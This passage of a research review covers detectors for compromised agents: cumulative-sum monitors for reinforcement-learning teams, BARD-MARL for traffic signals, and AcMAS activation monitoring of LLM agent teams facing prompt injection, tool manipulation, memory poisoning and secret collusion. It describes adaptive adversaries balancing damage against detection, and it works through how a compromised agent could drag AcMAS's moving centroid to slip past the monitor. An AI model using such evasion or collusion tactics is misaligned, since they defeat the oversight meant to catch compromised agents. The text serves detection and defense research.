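Suppose a teammate pushes with a force of −1 half the time and +1 the other half, and the observer can't predict which. The best Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. Every ordinary push then scores −0.5, which is exactly the expected mean for one dimension. But the variance of the score is 0, while the formula gives 0.5, so comparing measured and expected variances would have tested the Gaussian assumption better. A force of 0 gets the highest possible score, even though the teammate never applies it. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that one Gaussian may fit badly when the true distribution has several peaks, and suggest that a central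 monitor may then work better.

### The two-sided cumulative sum

A score that is too high can therefore be as suspicious as one that is too low. The detector runs two cumulative sums, which both start at 0:

c⁺ₜ = max(0, c⁺ₜ₋₁ + (zₜ − m)/σ − w)

c⁻ₜ = max(0, c⁻ₜ₋₁ − (zₜ − m)/σ − w)

where m = −d/2 and σ = √(d/2). Here w is no longer a window size but the allowance for noise. The sum c⁺ grows when the score stays above its mean, and c⁻ grows when it stays below. The observer raises an alarm when either sum crosses its threshold.

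Take a teammate with a four-dimensional action, and suppose that the squared distance of its action from the prediction is 12 at every step. An ordinary teammate would reach 12 on only about 1.7% of steps. The score is −6, which is 4 below the mean of −2, or 2.83 standard deviations. With an allowance of 0.5, c⁻ grows by 2.33 per step:

2.33, 4.66, 6.99, 9.31, 11.64

With a threshold of 10, the alarm comes at step 5. The other sum stays at 0 throughout.

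The score has no lower limit but cannot rise above 0. If the same teammate took the predicted mean action at every step, its score would be 1.41 standard deviations above the mean score, and c⁺ would grow by 0.91 per step and cross 10 at step 11. A teammate whose normal policy varies its actions should not stay that close to the mean action for so long. In the example of the two pushes, c⁺ would also eventually detect a teammate that stopped pushing, even though each action got the best possible score.

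The allowance has a large effect on accuracy. For direct control of actions in the walking-robot game, raising the allowance from 0 to 0.5 increased the AUC from 0.79 to 0.99. Without an allowance, c⁻ does not tend to return to 0 in ordinary play, so chance variation can push it up. But too large an allowance can hide an attack. When Kazari and colleagues raised it to 1, the AUC for random actions in the same game fell from 0.99 to 0.55, probably because these actions shifted the average score by less than one standard deviation.

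The allowance ranged from 0.05 to 0.75, depending on the game. For every attack, the chosen value was the best of the three tried or within 0.05 of it, so a team that had to choose before seeing any attack might do worse.

They also replaced the cumulative sum with the windowed average from the first study. The cumulative sum usually did better, most clearly against random actions in the walking-robot game, where its AUC was 0.995, compared with 0.68 for the windowed average. The windowed average did better in four of the 20 combinations of game and attack.

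### Do only harmless attacks escape?

The 2025 study uses four games. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. Tag is a continuous version of the earlier chase. In World Comm, four agents pursue an opponent among forests where agents can hide, and a leader who can see everyone coordinates the pursuit. In Pistonball, ten pistons move up and down to roll a ball across the screen.

The direct attack again does as much damage as it can. The random attack replaces the teammate's actions with random ones. The gradient attack changes every component of the intended action slightly in the direction that lowers the teammate's estimate of future reward. Two adaptive adversaries also know how the detector works and balance damage against the risk of detection. The table gives the team's average reward per episode, followed by the detector's AUC. Each result comes from 500 episodes.

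| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 | 101.8 | 37.6 | 228.6 |
| Direct | −107.6; 0.996 | 64.9; 0.993 | 26.7; 0.995 | 83.1; 0.999 |
| Random | −75.6; 0.995 | 68.1; 0.843 | 30.4; 0.677 | 202.1; 0.997 |
| Gradient | −42.7; 0.674 | 90.4; 0.653 | 34.7; 0.884 | 215.1; 0.581 |
| Adaptive, bolder | −96.9; 0.929 | 65.1; 0.988 | 27.8; 0.992 | 95.5; 0.907 |
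| Adaptive, more cautious | −89.6; 0.954 | 69.2; 0.968 | 30.1; 0.912 | 139.3; 0.876 |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape detection. The claim fits the direct attack, which did the most damage in every game and was always detected with an AUC above 0.99. It also fits the gradient attack in Pistonball, which was detected with an AUC of 0.581 but did only 9% as much damage as the direct attack.

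World Comm is an exception, where random actions cut the reward from 37.6 to 30.4. The paper calls this loss negligible, but it is 19% of the team's normal reward and 66% of the damage done by the direct attack. The AUC was only 0.677, so an attacked episode would look more normal than a harmless one about a third of the time. The gradient attack in Multiwalker is another exception. It cut the reward from −12.7 to −42.7, about 32% of the direct attack's damage, at an AUC of 0.674.

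The damage an attack does is a poor guide to how easy it is to detect. Random actions did 66% as much damage as the direct attack in both Multiwalker and World Comm, but the AUC for detecting them was 0.995 in Multiwalker and 0.677 in World Comm. In World Comm, the gradient attack did less than half as much damage as random actions but was much easier to detect.

According to the paper, attacks escape detection when they resemble the teammate's normal policy. In World Comm, they may also escape because the observers couldn't predict the teammate well. The expected score of −4.5 implies that the teammate is the leader, the only agent with a nine-dimensional action. The leader always sees every agent, but the others don't, so they may lack the information that determines its choices. Their predictions would then be broad, and a random action would often fall within them.

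The gradient attack may escape detection because the score depends on squared deviations. If an attack on a four-dimensional action shifts each component of y by 0.5, the expected squared distance rises from 4 to 5 and the mean score falls from −2 to −2.5, a change of 0.35 standard deviations. An allowance of 0.5 standard deviations is larger than this change, so c⁻ tends to drift back to 0 however long the attack lasts.

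Squaring also discards the direction of the shift. If the attack always pushed in the same direction, the average of each component of y over 16 steps would be about two standard errors from 0, which a separate test could detect. That test would work less well if the direction changed with the situation, as it can in a gradient attack.

The older method with three intervals per dimension did better than the Gaussian one in four cases, the random and gradient attacks in both Tag and World Comm. Against the gradient attack in Tag, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.653 for the Gaussian method. Kazari and colleagues suggest that a small change can push an action across the boundary between two intervals, which makes it look like a different action. Running both detectors might therefore catch more attacks, but each additional detector would also add false alarms.

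### Adversaries that know the detector

An adaptive adversary can avoid some alarms by keeping the teammate's behaviour closer to normal, but this usually limits the harm it can do. The 2023 study measured this trade-off by testing adversaries ranging from bold to cautious at a fixed false positive rate. In both StarCraft battles and Tag, the team was more likely to succeed against the adversaries that escaped detection most often.

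Foraging was the exception, because there Kazari and colleagues trained an adversary that did as much damage as the direct attack while the team detected it in only about 20% of episodes. The detector had an AUC of 0.979 against the direct attack, so good performance against an adversary that ignores the detector is weak evidence of how well it will work against one that takes it into account.

The researchers offer two explanations. The agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict another's actions. Alternatively, the task may require such specific cooperation that a small change in one agent's policy causes a large loss.

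Averaging scores over an episode could hide the second. Suppose an episode lasts 25 steps and ordinary actions average −0.4. If a compromised forager departs from normal behaviour only once, with a score of −3, the episode's average falls only to −0.50. That one step could be when another agent needed its help to collect the food.

The AUC of 0.979 suggests that the observers could predict their teammate reasonably well, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. A direct test would be to give the observers the teammate's own observations. If the cautious adversary still went undetected, the second explanation would be more likely, and the team would need a score that gives more weight to the most consequential decisions.

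In the 2025 study, the bolder adaptive adversary did 89% to 99% as much damage as the direct attack. The detector's AUC against it was above 0.98 in Tag and World Comm, but 0.929 in Multiwalker and 0.907 in Pistonball. In Pistonball, the adversary therefore made the detector noticeably less accurate while still doing nearly as much damage. The more cautious version did 61% as much damage as the direct attack in Pistonball, with an AUC of 0.876.

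These adversaries may not be the best possible. In Multiwalker, the more cautious one did less damage than the bolder one and was also easier to detect (0.954 compared with 0.929). An adversary with the best trade-off between damage and detection wouldn't do worse on both, so a better one might do more damage at the same risk of detection. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) derives the optimal trade-off mathematically for a different setting, in which the players coordinate through a public signal that an adversary can corrupt.

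In the 2025 games, the team usually detected the most damaging attacks within five steps, and adaptive adversaries took about as long to detect in most games. The 2025 average detection time includes only episodes in which the team detected the attack, whereas the 2023 average also counts misses, so the two aren't comparable. Leaving out misses could make detection of a cautious adversary look much faster than it is.

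### Flagging the right agent

Before removing a compromised teammate, a team needs to know which one it is. Agents might detect an attack from their own observations, since a compromised teammate changes what they see. Kazari and colleagues tested this by having each agent apply the framework of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, to its own observations. Against the direct attack, this method reached AUCs of only 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag. Even a good detector of this type could not have identified which agent was compromised.

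Predicting each teammate separately solves this problem in principle and also allows for several compromised agents. With two compromised agents in Multiwalker and Pistonball, the AUC stayed between 0.983 and 0.998, even though a detection counted only if the team flagged both.

Neither study reports how often observers flag an honest teammate during an attack. Honest agents may face situations that never arise in normal play, such as a partner that suddenly drops its side of the package. A network trained only on normal episodes could assign their responses a low probability. A team that removed every flagged agent might then lose its honest members too.

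False alarms also become more likely as the team grows. If the false positive rate is 1% for each agent and the alarms are independent, a team of ten will flag at least one agent in 9.6% of episodes without an attack. If the agents share one network for each agent they monitor, Pistonball needs ten networks instead of up to 90. Kazari and colleagues found that sharing didn't reduce accuracy overall, but it works only if the agents' observations have the same dimensions and a similar structure.

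Dán reports a 36% win rate for teams that detect a compromised agent and respond, compared with 0% for MAPPO, a standard training method for teams, and 35% for a method called EIR-MAPPO. An "oracle" reached 75%, which presumably represents a team that is told which agent is compromised. If so, detection delays and mistakes probably account for much of the gap between 36% and 75%.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) proposes a method that learns to coordinate a team well without identifying which agents are compromised. The paper also points out that even when screening raises a correct alarm, it can't undo an action that an agent has already carried out.

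### Why a teammate is easier to check than a stranger

In these studies, the reference population is the agent that the team wants to monitor. Its policy is fixed, and the designers can run it as often as they like to record its normal behavior. The 20,000 training episodes in Tag contain up to 500,000 steps, whereas Gleave and colleagues had 20,000 timesteps against each opponent in the robot contests. The observers can also learn a hypothesis about the teammate from the recordings, while some tests for repeated games need an expert to state one.

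None of this is available for an unknown agent. A teammate that plays as usual shouldn't score badly just for being unfamiliar, as the new wrestlers in Sumo Humans did, because its actions are compared only with its own policy.

Observers still lack the teammate's own observations. If a central monitor had them and a copy of the policy, it could calculate the correct action probabilities directly. For a policy that always takes the same action after the same observations, any other action would prove that something had interfered with the agent or its inputs. The monitor would also have to verify the observations, since an adversary that corrupts them can cause harmful actions without changing the policy.

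The advantage lasts only while the teammate's policy stays fixed. A team that accepts agents from other designers, or lets its members keep learning while they work, has no fixed policy to sample and faces much the same problem as a player facing an unfamiliar opponent.

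## Networks of agents: traffic signals and teams of language models

When there is no record of each agent's normal policy, a detector can compare the agents with one another and look for outliers. Two methods from 2026 do this. *BARD-MARL* ranks traffic signals by how unusual each one is within its grid. *When Agents Go Rogue* measures how far each language-model agent's activations are from a single average representing all normal agents. Both methods assume that honest agents resemble each other.

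### How BARD-MARL scores a junction

In the traffic simulator SUMO, each agent controls the signals at one junction, observes local traffic and receives information from neighbouring junctions. BayesG, a previously trained communication method, gives each link a probability q that the agent uses it at that moment. Some agents are Byzantine, meaning they behave arbitrarily because of a fault or an attack. The detector has to identify them from a recording of a run.

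The detector uses two kinds of evidence. The first is a policy graph, which summarises how a junction behaves. The detector sorts the observations of all junctions into eight clusters of similar traffic conditions. Each node in the graph pairs a cluster with a chosen signal phase, and each edge is a step from one pair to the next. With four phases, a junction can have up to 32 nodes, but one that is stuck on a single phase has at most eight. The detector records the graph's size, density and randomness, along with simpler statistics such as the average reward and how often the junction used its most common phase.

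The second kind of evidence comes from the link probabilities. For each junction, the detector computes

k = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ [q log(q/0.2) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.8)]

where T is the number of steps and j runs over the junction's neighbours. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a prior assumption that an agent uses each link 20% of the time. A link with q = 0.2 adds nothing, and one with q = 0.9 adds 1.15. The formula adds up the neighbours instead of averaging them, so an honest junction in the middle of the grid can score higher than an honest one in a corner simply because it has more links.

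An Isolation Forest uses the features to rank the agents by how unusual they are. It repeatedly picks a random feature and splits the agents at a random value, and an unusual agent tends to end up alone after few splits. Suppose 24 junctions use their most-used phase between 30% and 50% of the time, and a faulty one uses its own 100% of the time. A single random split on that feature has a 71% chance of isolating the faulty junction.

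The study compares four versions of the detector. One uses only the policy graph, and another uses only the link score k. The third, V1, rescales the forest's score and k to between 0 and 1, then averages them. The fourth, V2, gives the forest all the features together.

### Four faults on two grids

A junction with the fixed-action fault always shows the same phase. Observation flipping inverts the queue information a junction reports, and random noise disturbs its sensors. In the coordinated attack, several junctions aim for the same phase. In the study, 10%, 20% or 30% of the agents are faulty, and the table gives AUCs averaged over those three shares. The last column is for a simple baseline that flags agents whose observations deviate statistically from the rest.

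| Fault | Agents | Policy graph | Links | V1 | V2 | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | 25 | 0.584 | 0.289 | 0.364 | 0.592 | 0.337 |
| | 100 | 0.895 | 0.340 | 0.742 | 0.905 | 0.705 |
| Observation flip | 25 | 0.589 | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.636 | 0.620 |
| | 100 | 0.503 | 0.331 | 0.388 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| Random noise | 25 | 0.541 | 0.538 | 0.530 | 0.488 | 0.511 |
| | 100 | 0.524 | 0.348 | 0.411 | 0.541 | 0.607 |
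| Coordinated | 25 | 0.602 | 0.324 | 0.392 | 0.607 | 0.380 |
| | 100 | 0.880 | 0.341 | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.713 |

The policy graph works well for faults that change a junction's actions directly, at least on the large grid. Sensor noise is nearly undetectable with any version. On the small grid, a baseline that checks messages for consistency had AUCs of 0.736 for observation flipping, 0.551 for fixed actions and 0.608 for coordinated attacks, so V2 had little or no advantage over it. Ranking agents by reward gave an AUC of exactly 0.500 everywhere, as it would if all junctions shared one reward.

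The link score is harder to explain. An AUC of 0.289 means faulty junctions usually looked more normal than honest ones, so reversing the ranking would give 0.711. But a defender couldn't know in advance to reverse it, because the unreversed score worked for observation flipping on the small grid. On the large grid, its AUC was between 0.331 and 0.348 for all four faults. Such similar values for different faults suggest the score may have depended more on where the faulty junctions were than on what they did.

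The share of faulty agents also matters. With 10% of the small grid under a coordinated attack, the policy graph had an AUC of 0.917. Its average over 10%, 20% and 30% was 0.602, so its average for the two larger shares must have been about 0.44, worse than chance. Several junctions that behave alike form their own group, so an Isolation Forest needs more splits to separate each one. On the large grid, V2's AUC fell less, from 0.982 at 10% to an average of about 0.84 for the two larger shares.

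The study reports F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, for only four of its strongest conditions, all with 10% of agents faulty. On the small grid, F1 was 0.50 for V1 under observation flipping and 0.48 for the policy graph under the coordinated attack. On the large grid, V2 scored 0.76 for fixed actions and 0.78 for the coordinated attack. The study doesn't report precision and recall separately, but on the large grid both equal F1. The detector flags ten agents there and ten are faulty, so it misses one faulty agent for every honest one it flags. For fixed actions, it found 7.6 of the ten faulty junctions on average and wrongly flagged 2.4 honest ones, despite an AUC of 0.982. On the small grid, 10% is 2.5 agents, so precision, recall and F1 may differ slightly.

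### Flagging a fixed number of agents

These F1 scores depend on the contamination rate, which is the share of agents that the detector assumes to be faulty. The study sets this rate to the true share of faulty agents. In a network of 20 honest agents with an assumed rate of 20%, BARD-MARL would wrongly flag four. A better ranking wouldn't prevent these errors, because the detector would still flag the four highest-ranked agents.

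Assuming the wrong share of faulty junctions causes errors in attacked networks too. If two of 25 junctions are faulty and the defender assumes 20%, at least three of the five flagged junctions are not faulty. If 30 of 100 are faulty and the defender assumes 10%, the detector flags only ten and misses at least 20 faulty junctions.

A fixed threshold on the suspicion score would allow the detector to flag nobody. But this wouldn't work with V1's scores, because V1 rescales them within each run. The agent with the most unusual policy graph always gets the maximum for that half of the score, so at least one agent has a total of 0.5 or more even when every agent is honest. A defender would need scores that use the same scale in every run, and clean runs to set the threshold. The study leaves this for future work.

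### Cutting links to flagged junctions

After flagging agents, BARD-MARL can cut their links by setting their entries in each neighbour's attention matrix to zero. The other agents then ignore messages from the flagged ones, and the policy needs no retraining. Cutting links failed to meet the study's preset criteria for success across all conditions, and in one condition with random noise it did statistically significant harm.

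That harm is unsurprising if the links were cut using a poor ranking. For random noise, the detector was close to chance, so most of the flagged junctions were probably honest, and cutting them off would have removed useful information. Even with perfect detection, cutting links only protects neighbours from bad messages. A faulty junction can still show the wrong phase and cause queues that reach them.

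### A centroid for language-model agents

*When Agents Go Rogue* introduces AcMAS, a detector for teams of large language model agents. Each agent reads a task and messages from other agents, then writes a reply. An attacker can plant false information in what an agent reads without making the agent's replies look suspicious, so AcMAS examines the agent's activations instead of its text.

For each reply, AcMAS takes the activations in the model's final layer at the last word or word fragment that the model generates. This vector h depends on everything the agent has read and written so far. From harmless runs, AcMAS computes a centroid, the average of M such vectors after scaling each to length 1:

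μ = (1/M) Σ h/‖h‖

It is a much simpler summary than the mixture model used for robot activations, since it has one centre and no record of how widely normal vectors spread in each direction. The divergence of a new reply is

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28°.

Computing the centroid requires only harmless runs, but setting the threshold requires examples of attacks. The researchers chose the threshold that maximised F1 on labelled data. The best value was between 0.10 and 0.14 in all five test settings, so they used 0.12 as the default. Lowering it to 0.08 raised the false positive rate to 12%, and raising it to 0.16 caused the detector to miss 15% of compromised agents.

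AcMAS has one version for teams that act together in rounds and another for teams whose members act in turn as tasks reach them. In the first, it checks every agent in each round and then updates the centroid:

new μ = 0.7 × old μ + 0.3 × average of h/‖h‖ over unflagged agents

In the second, it checks only the agents that are currently working and keeps the centroid fixed.

### Detection and false alarms

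The researchers tested AcMAS on three kinds of attack. Stealthy prompt injection adds misleading text to questions from CSQA (common sense) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Tool manipulation, based on the InjecAgent dataset, inserts malicious instructions into the output of tools such as a note-search program. Memory poisoning plants false facts in an agent's memory, using PoisonRAG and the question-answering dataset HotPotQA.

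The table compares AcMAS with G-Safeguard, which had the highest F1 of the four baselines in nine of the ten settings. G-Safeguard trains a neural network on labelled graphs of the messages between agents. Each cell gives F1, then the false positive rate, for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Dataset | AcMAS, in rounds | AcMAS, in turn | G-Safeguard, in rounds | G-Safeguard, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.95; 4% | 0.94; 5% | 0.74; 20% | 0.46; 45% |
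| GSM8K | 0.95; 5% | 0.94; 6% | 0.71; 23% | 0.44; 47% |
| InjecAgent | 0.93; 6% | 0.92; 7% | 0.69; 26% | 0.41; 50% |
| PoisonRAG | 0.95; 4% | 0.94; 5% | 0.72; 22% | 0.43; 48% |
| HotPotQA | 0.94; 5% | 0.93; 6% | 0.70; 25% | 0.42; 49% |

The other baselines were BlindGuard, which learns from message graphs without labels, and the general graph-anomaly methods PERM and TAM. PERM beat G-Safeguard only on InjecAgent with agents acting in turn, where its F1 was 0.43. AcMAS was also more than 97% accurate with DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and in teams of 8 to 80 agents.

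G-Safeguard's low F1 may be partly due to its threshold. When agents acted in rounds, G-Safeguard ranked them fairly well, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.94. AcMAS still ranked them better, with AUCs of 0.987 or more.

A false positive rate of 4% per agent is high for a large team. If errors are independent, a team of eight with no compromised agents has a 28% chance of at least one false alarm in a round, and a team of 80 has a 96% chance. The F1 scores also come from tests in which up to 40% of the team was compromised. If only one agent in a hundred were compromised and the true positive rate were 95%, about one alarm in five would be correct.

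AcMAS limits the harm from a false alarm by keeping the flagged agent in the team. It moves the agent's activations towards the centroid, moving them further if the divergence is larger, and has the agent write its reply again. On HotPotQA, where each agent does one part of a chain of reasoning, the team completed 96% of tasks this way, compared with 68% when G-Safeguard removed flagged agents. However, the strongest correction replaces the activations with the centroid, which contains nothing specific to the question. The paper doesn't explain how the agent recovers the right answer in that case.

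### New attacks and new tasks

The narrow range of best thresholds suggests that AcMAS can detect attacks it wasn't tuned on, as long as the task is familiar. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) provides some independent support. It trains linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to detect when an agent has read a malicious instruction. Across eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the probes had AUCs above 0.90 on unseen attacks, instructions and groups of tasks. However, unlike a centroid, these probes learn from labelled attacks, and the study concerns single agents.

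AcMAS does badly when the task changes. It flagged every honest agent on InjecAgent when its centroid came from 100 harmless CSQA runs. Adding 100 harmless InjecAgent runs to the average left the false positive rate at 100%, but the rate fell to 16% with 200 added runs and 7% with 300. When the task changed to PoisonRAG instead, 100 added runs brought the rate down to 19%. The researchers say computing a new centroid from 50 to 100 runs of the new task also works.

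The moving update can't solve this problem by itself because it learns only from unflagged agents, and when AcMAS flags every agent, it has nothing to learn from. Somebody has to supply runs known to be harmless.

### How a compromised agent can move the centroid

The moving update improves detection in a familiar task. Without it, F1 on HotPotQA fell from 0.95 to 0.87 for agents acting in rounds. But a compromised agent that escapes detection becomes part of the average and pulls the centroid towards itself. Its later behaviour then looks more normal, so it can move further from the honest agents without being flagged.

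Suppose one agent in eight is compromised, the honest agents' vectors all point in the same direction, and the compromised agent always stays just inside the 28° threshold. The centroid shifts about 4° towards the compromised agent before the honest agents' vectors balance its own. The compromised agent can then be 32° from the honest agents, a divergence of 0.15 from the original centroid. If 40% of the team is compromised and coordinates in this way, the centroid shifts by 18° and the divergence can reach 0.32.

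At 50%, the centroid shifts by 28°, which puts the honest agents at the threshold. Once AcMAS flags them, they no longer contribute to the update, and the compromised agents determine what counts as normal. In practice this could happen earlier, because honest agents vary and some would cross the threshold sooner.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied this kind of attack for detectors of malicious network traffic. One of their update rules is

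new c = c + (1/n)(x − c)

where c is the centroid, x a new data point and n the number of points that the detector effectively remembers. AcMAS's update has the same form, with the average of the unflagged agents as x and 0.3 in place of 1/n, so its memory is only about three rounds long. After ten rounds, the original harmless runs make up less than 3% of the centroid.

If the detector keeps all its data, the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance it wants to move the centroid. Kloft and Laskov show that the number grows only linearly if the detector has a finite memory. They also show that limiting either the attacker's share of the data or the false alarms the attack may cause puts an upper bound on the shift.

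*When Agents Go Rogue* leaves adaptive attacks for future work and suggests admitting only samples classified as harmless into the update. But the update already does that, and Kloft and Laskov's attacker succeeds by sending only points that the detector accepts. A better safeguard would be to keep the original centroid and stop updating if the updated centroid moves too far from it. This would also block some legitimate changes, so a person would have to decide when to record a new set of harmless runs.

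### Compromised, or only given different instructions?

Mohsin and Rahman (2026) report the most direct independent test of AcMAS in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*. They registered their prediction in advance and wrote their own version of the detection step because the AcMAS code was not public. They applied this detector to committees of three to eight language-model agents that discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. Some agents received a secret instruction to steer the vote towards the worse option. Others received the same instruction with a note that they had decided to refuse it, and they did refuse. A further group received a private instruction to coordinate honestly.

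The detector flagged 88% of the colluding agents, but also 85% of those that refused, 76% of the honest coordinators and 19% of agents with no extra instruction. Its AUC was 0.930 for separating colluders from ordinary agents but only 0.568 for separating colluders from agents that refused. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that it detects whether an agent received the instruction, whether or not the agent acts on it.

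Their version may differ from the original, and secret collusion is a different threat from a poisoned memory. But the original results could have the same explanation. In *When Agents Go Rogue*'s example of memory poisoning, the compromised agent has a different system prompt (its standing instructions), which tells it to convince the others of its answer. A detector could score well by recognising the unusual prompt. To rule this out, the researchers would need to include agents with equally unusual but harmless prompts.

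A classifier that used no information from inside the model, only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size, separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUC of 0.883. The AUC fell to 0.542 when the comparison was with agents that had been instructed to collude and refused.

Other work supports using activations but not the idea that one detector suits every team. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions and applied them to a blackjack game in which agents pass secret signals in ordinary conversation. The best method for each of four models had an AUC of at least 0.99. The probes transferred only partially to collusion that arose without instruction. Mohsin and Rahman found that this type of probe, too, could not distinguish colluders from agents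 that refused to collude.

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, tested a detector that needs no labelled attacks. It translates each agent's activations into words and looks for two agents that share more concepts with each other than with the rest of the team. The average AUC was 0.921 when honest agents had the same role, but 0.519 when they had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers. Honest agents with related jobs also share concepts that the others lack. The agents with different roles gave only one observation each, compared with three for those with the same role, which may explain part of the drop.

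### Who can read the activations

AcMAS needs the final layer's output for every reply, so it has to run inside the program that runs the model. Companies that offer their models only as an online service don't normally provide this output. AcMAS also needs a separate centroid for each model, and the researchers did not test teams that mix different models.

A defender normally has no access to the activations of an agent that someone else owns. Even if the owner shared them, the defender could not easily check that they came from the agent's real replies. *When Agents Go Rogue* therefore recommends the method for open-weight models that an organisation runs itself, often to protect sensitive data. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) considers a harder case, in which users see the agents' collaboration and results but not their internal workings or system prompts.

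Text is a limited substitute. In 57% of the collusion attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Their classifier was given the option each agent supported in every round, but it caught only 5% of attempts at a false positive rate of 1%.

A defender can still monitor its own model while that model reads the other agent's messages. The probes for malicious instructions do this by reading the model's activations before it replies. They can show that a message contains an attack, but not whether the agent that sent it is compromised or only passed on text from somewhere else.

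## Unusual but harmless play

A density model gives the probability that a normal agent would produce a given record of play, but the defender wants the probability that the agent who produced it is an adversary. That second probability also depends on how often unfamiliar but harmless players produce such records and on how common adversaries are. A model fitted only to normal play provides neither number.

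### Players outside the reference population

In the three-action example from the start, a threshold of −1.4 on the average log-likelihood flags 48% of episodes played by an adversary that picks each move with equal probability. A beginner who doesn't know which move is best might play the same way and would be flagged just as often. Changing the threshold or the statistic would not help distinguish the two players, because they produce every possible record with the same probability.

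Other harmless players may be missing from the recordings. An innovator may find a good move that nobody in the reference population tried. If the recordings come from programs, they will lack human players. They will also lack any agent that finished training after the recordings ended. In the robot contests, two competent wrestlers from outside the reference population looked as improbable as an opponent that moved at random.

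An obvious remedy is to record such players and refit the model, but this can disable the detector. Suppose that 1% of the new reference population are beginners who pick their moves evenly. The probability of a record is then 0.99 times its probability under ordinary play plus 0.01 times its probability under a beginner's play. A beginner produces any given record of 100 moves with probability (1/3)¹⁰⁰, so the average log-likelihood can never fall below

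(ln 0.01 + 100 ln ⅓) / 100 = −1.14

With a threshold of −1.4, the detector no longer raises an alarm, whatever the opponent does. A threshold above −1.14 would bring some alarms back, but it would flag beginners first because they have the lowest scores. Real beginners have some preferences, which makes the problem less extreme. But every kind of harmless play that a designer adds to the model also makes adversaries who play that way harder to detect.

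### A Go adversary that plays like a novice

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case, in which an adversary was trained against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. (This is a different Wang from the one whose group built the backdoored players.) KataGo chooses its moves by searching ahead, and each step of the search is called a visit. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. The adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on a public server, where it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

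In a game that the researchers describe as typical, the adversary made poor moves from the start, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group of stones that looked dead. KataGo's stones gradually formed a closed loop around that part of the board, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the loop. KataGo failed to detect the danger and lost its stones, although until move 189 it could have saved them with a move that someone with a few months' experience might find.

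A detector that scores single moves would have difficulty distinguishing this adversary from a weak amateur. Both play badly from the opening, so a model fitted to strong players' games would assign low probability to both players' moves. A model fitted to the games of 17 kyu amateurs would classify the amateur's moves as normal, but it might do the same for the adversary's, since the adversary earned the same rank. Wang and colleagues did not fit a density model, so it is unclear how well one fitted to amateur games would separate the two.

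The adversary is easier to recognise over a longer stretch of play. These loops are normally very rare in Go, but the adversary produces them consistently. Even in the ten losses the researchers examined, it had set up a loop or come within one stone of it. A program that searched for surrounded loops would therefore do better than one that searched for improbable moves, but its designer would need to already know about the attack.

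Weak play isn't a reliable sign of an adversary. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without needing to play like a novice in the rest of the game. Harmless programs can also have novice habits. An early version of KataGo often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, much as human beginners do, and a model fitted to the latest version might well assign those moves a low probability.

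### Base rates

Suppose that one episode in 1,000 contains an attack, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 episodes, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless episodes, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are correct, or 8.7%. In general,

P(attack | alarm) = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

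where TPR and FPR are the two rates and π is the share of episodes that contain an attack.

Catching every attack would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9.1%. Lowering the false positive rate has a much larger effect. At a rate of 0.095%, half the alarms would be correct, and at about 0.001%, 99% would be.

Test results can hide this problem because researchers often use similar numbers of attacked and harmless episodes. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99% of this detector's alarms would be correct. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) criticizes standard test data for anomaly detection on similar grounds. In some of its examples, anomalies make up more than half of the data, whereas in most real settings the probability of an anomaly is only slightly above zero.

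In 2000, Stefan Axelsson pointed out that base rates matter in computer intrusion detection. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a false alarm rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They later traced this to the base rate. They preferred to have analysts sort through the alarms rather than risk missing attacks. In the example above, analysts would have to review about 12 episodes for every attack they found.

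An average false positive rate can also hide how unevenly false alarms are spread among players. Suppose that 2% of harmless players have an unusual style and that the detector flags them in half their episodes. These players alone would produce a false positive rate of 1%, even if the detector never flagged any other harmless player. Testing them again would not correct the mistake, because their style would keep triggering the detector.

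### Statistical screening for cheating in chess

Chess officials face the same problem when they look for players who secretly take moves from a chess program. Under the international chess federation's *Fair Play Regulations* (FIDE, 2024), officials presume cheating if a player's z-score exceeds an official threshold. The z-score measures how far the player's performance departs from what fair play would produce at a comparable rating. The test therefore compares a beginner with other beginners rather than with grandmasters, which avoids much of the problem with a single reference population.

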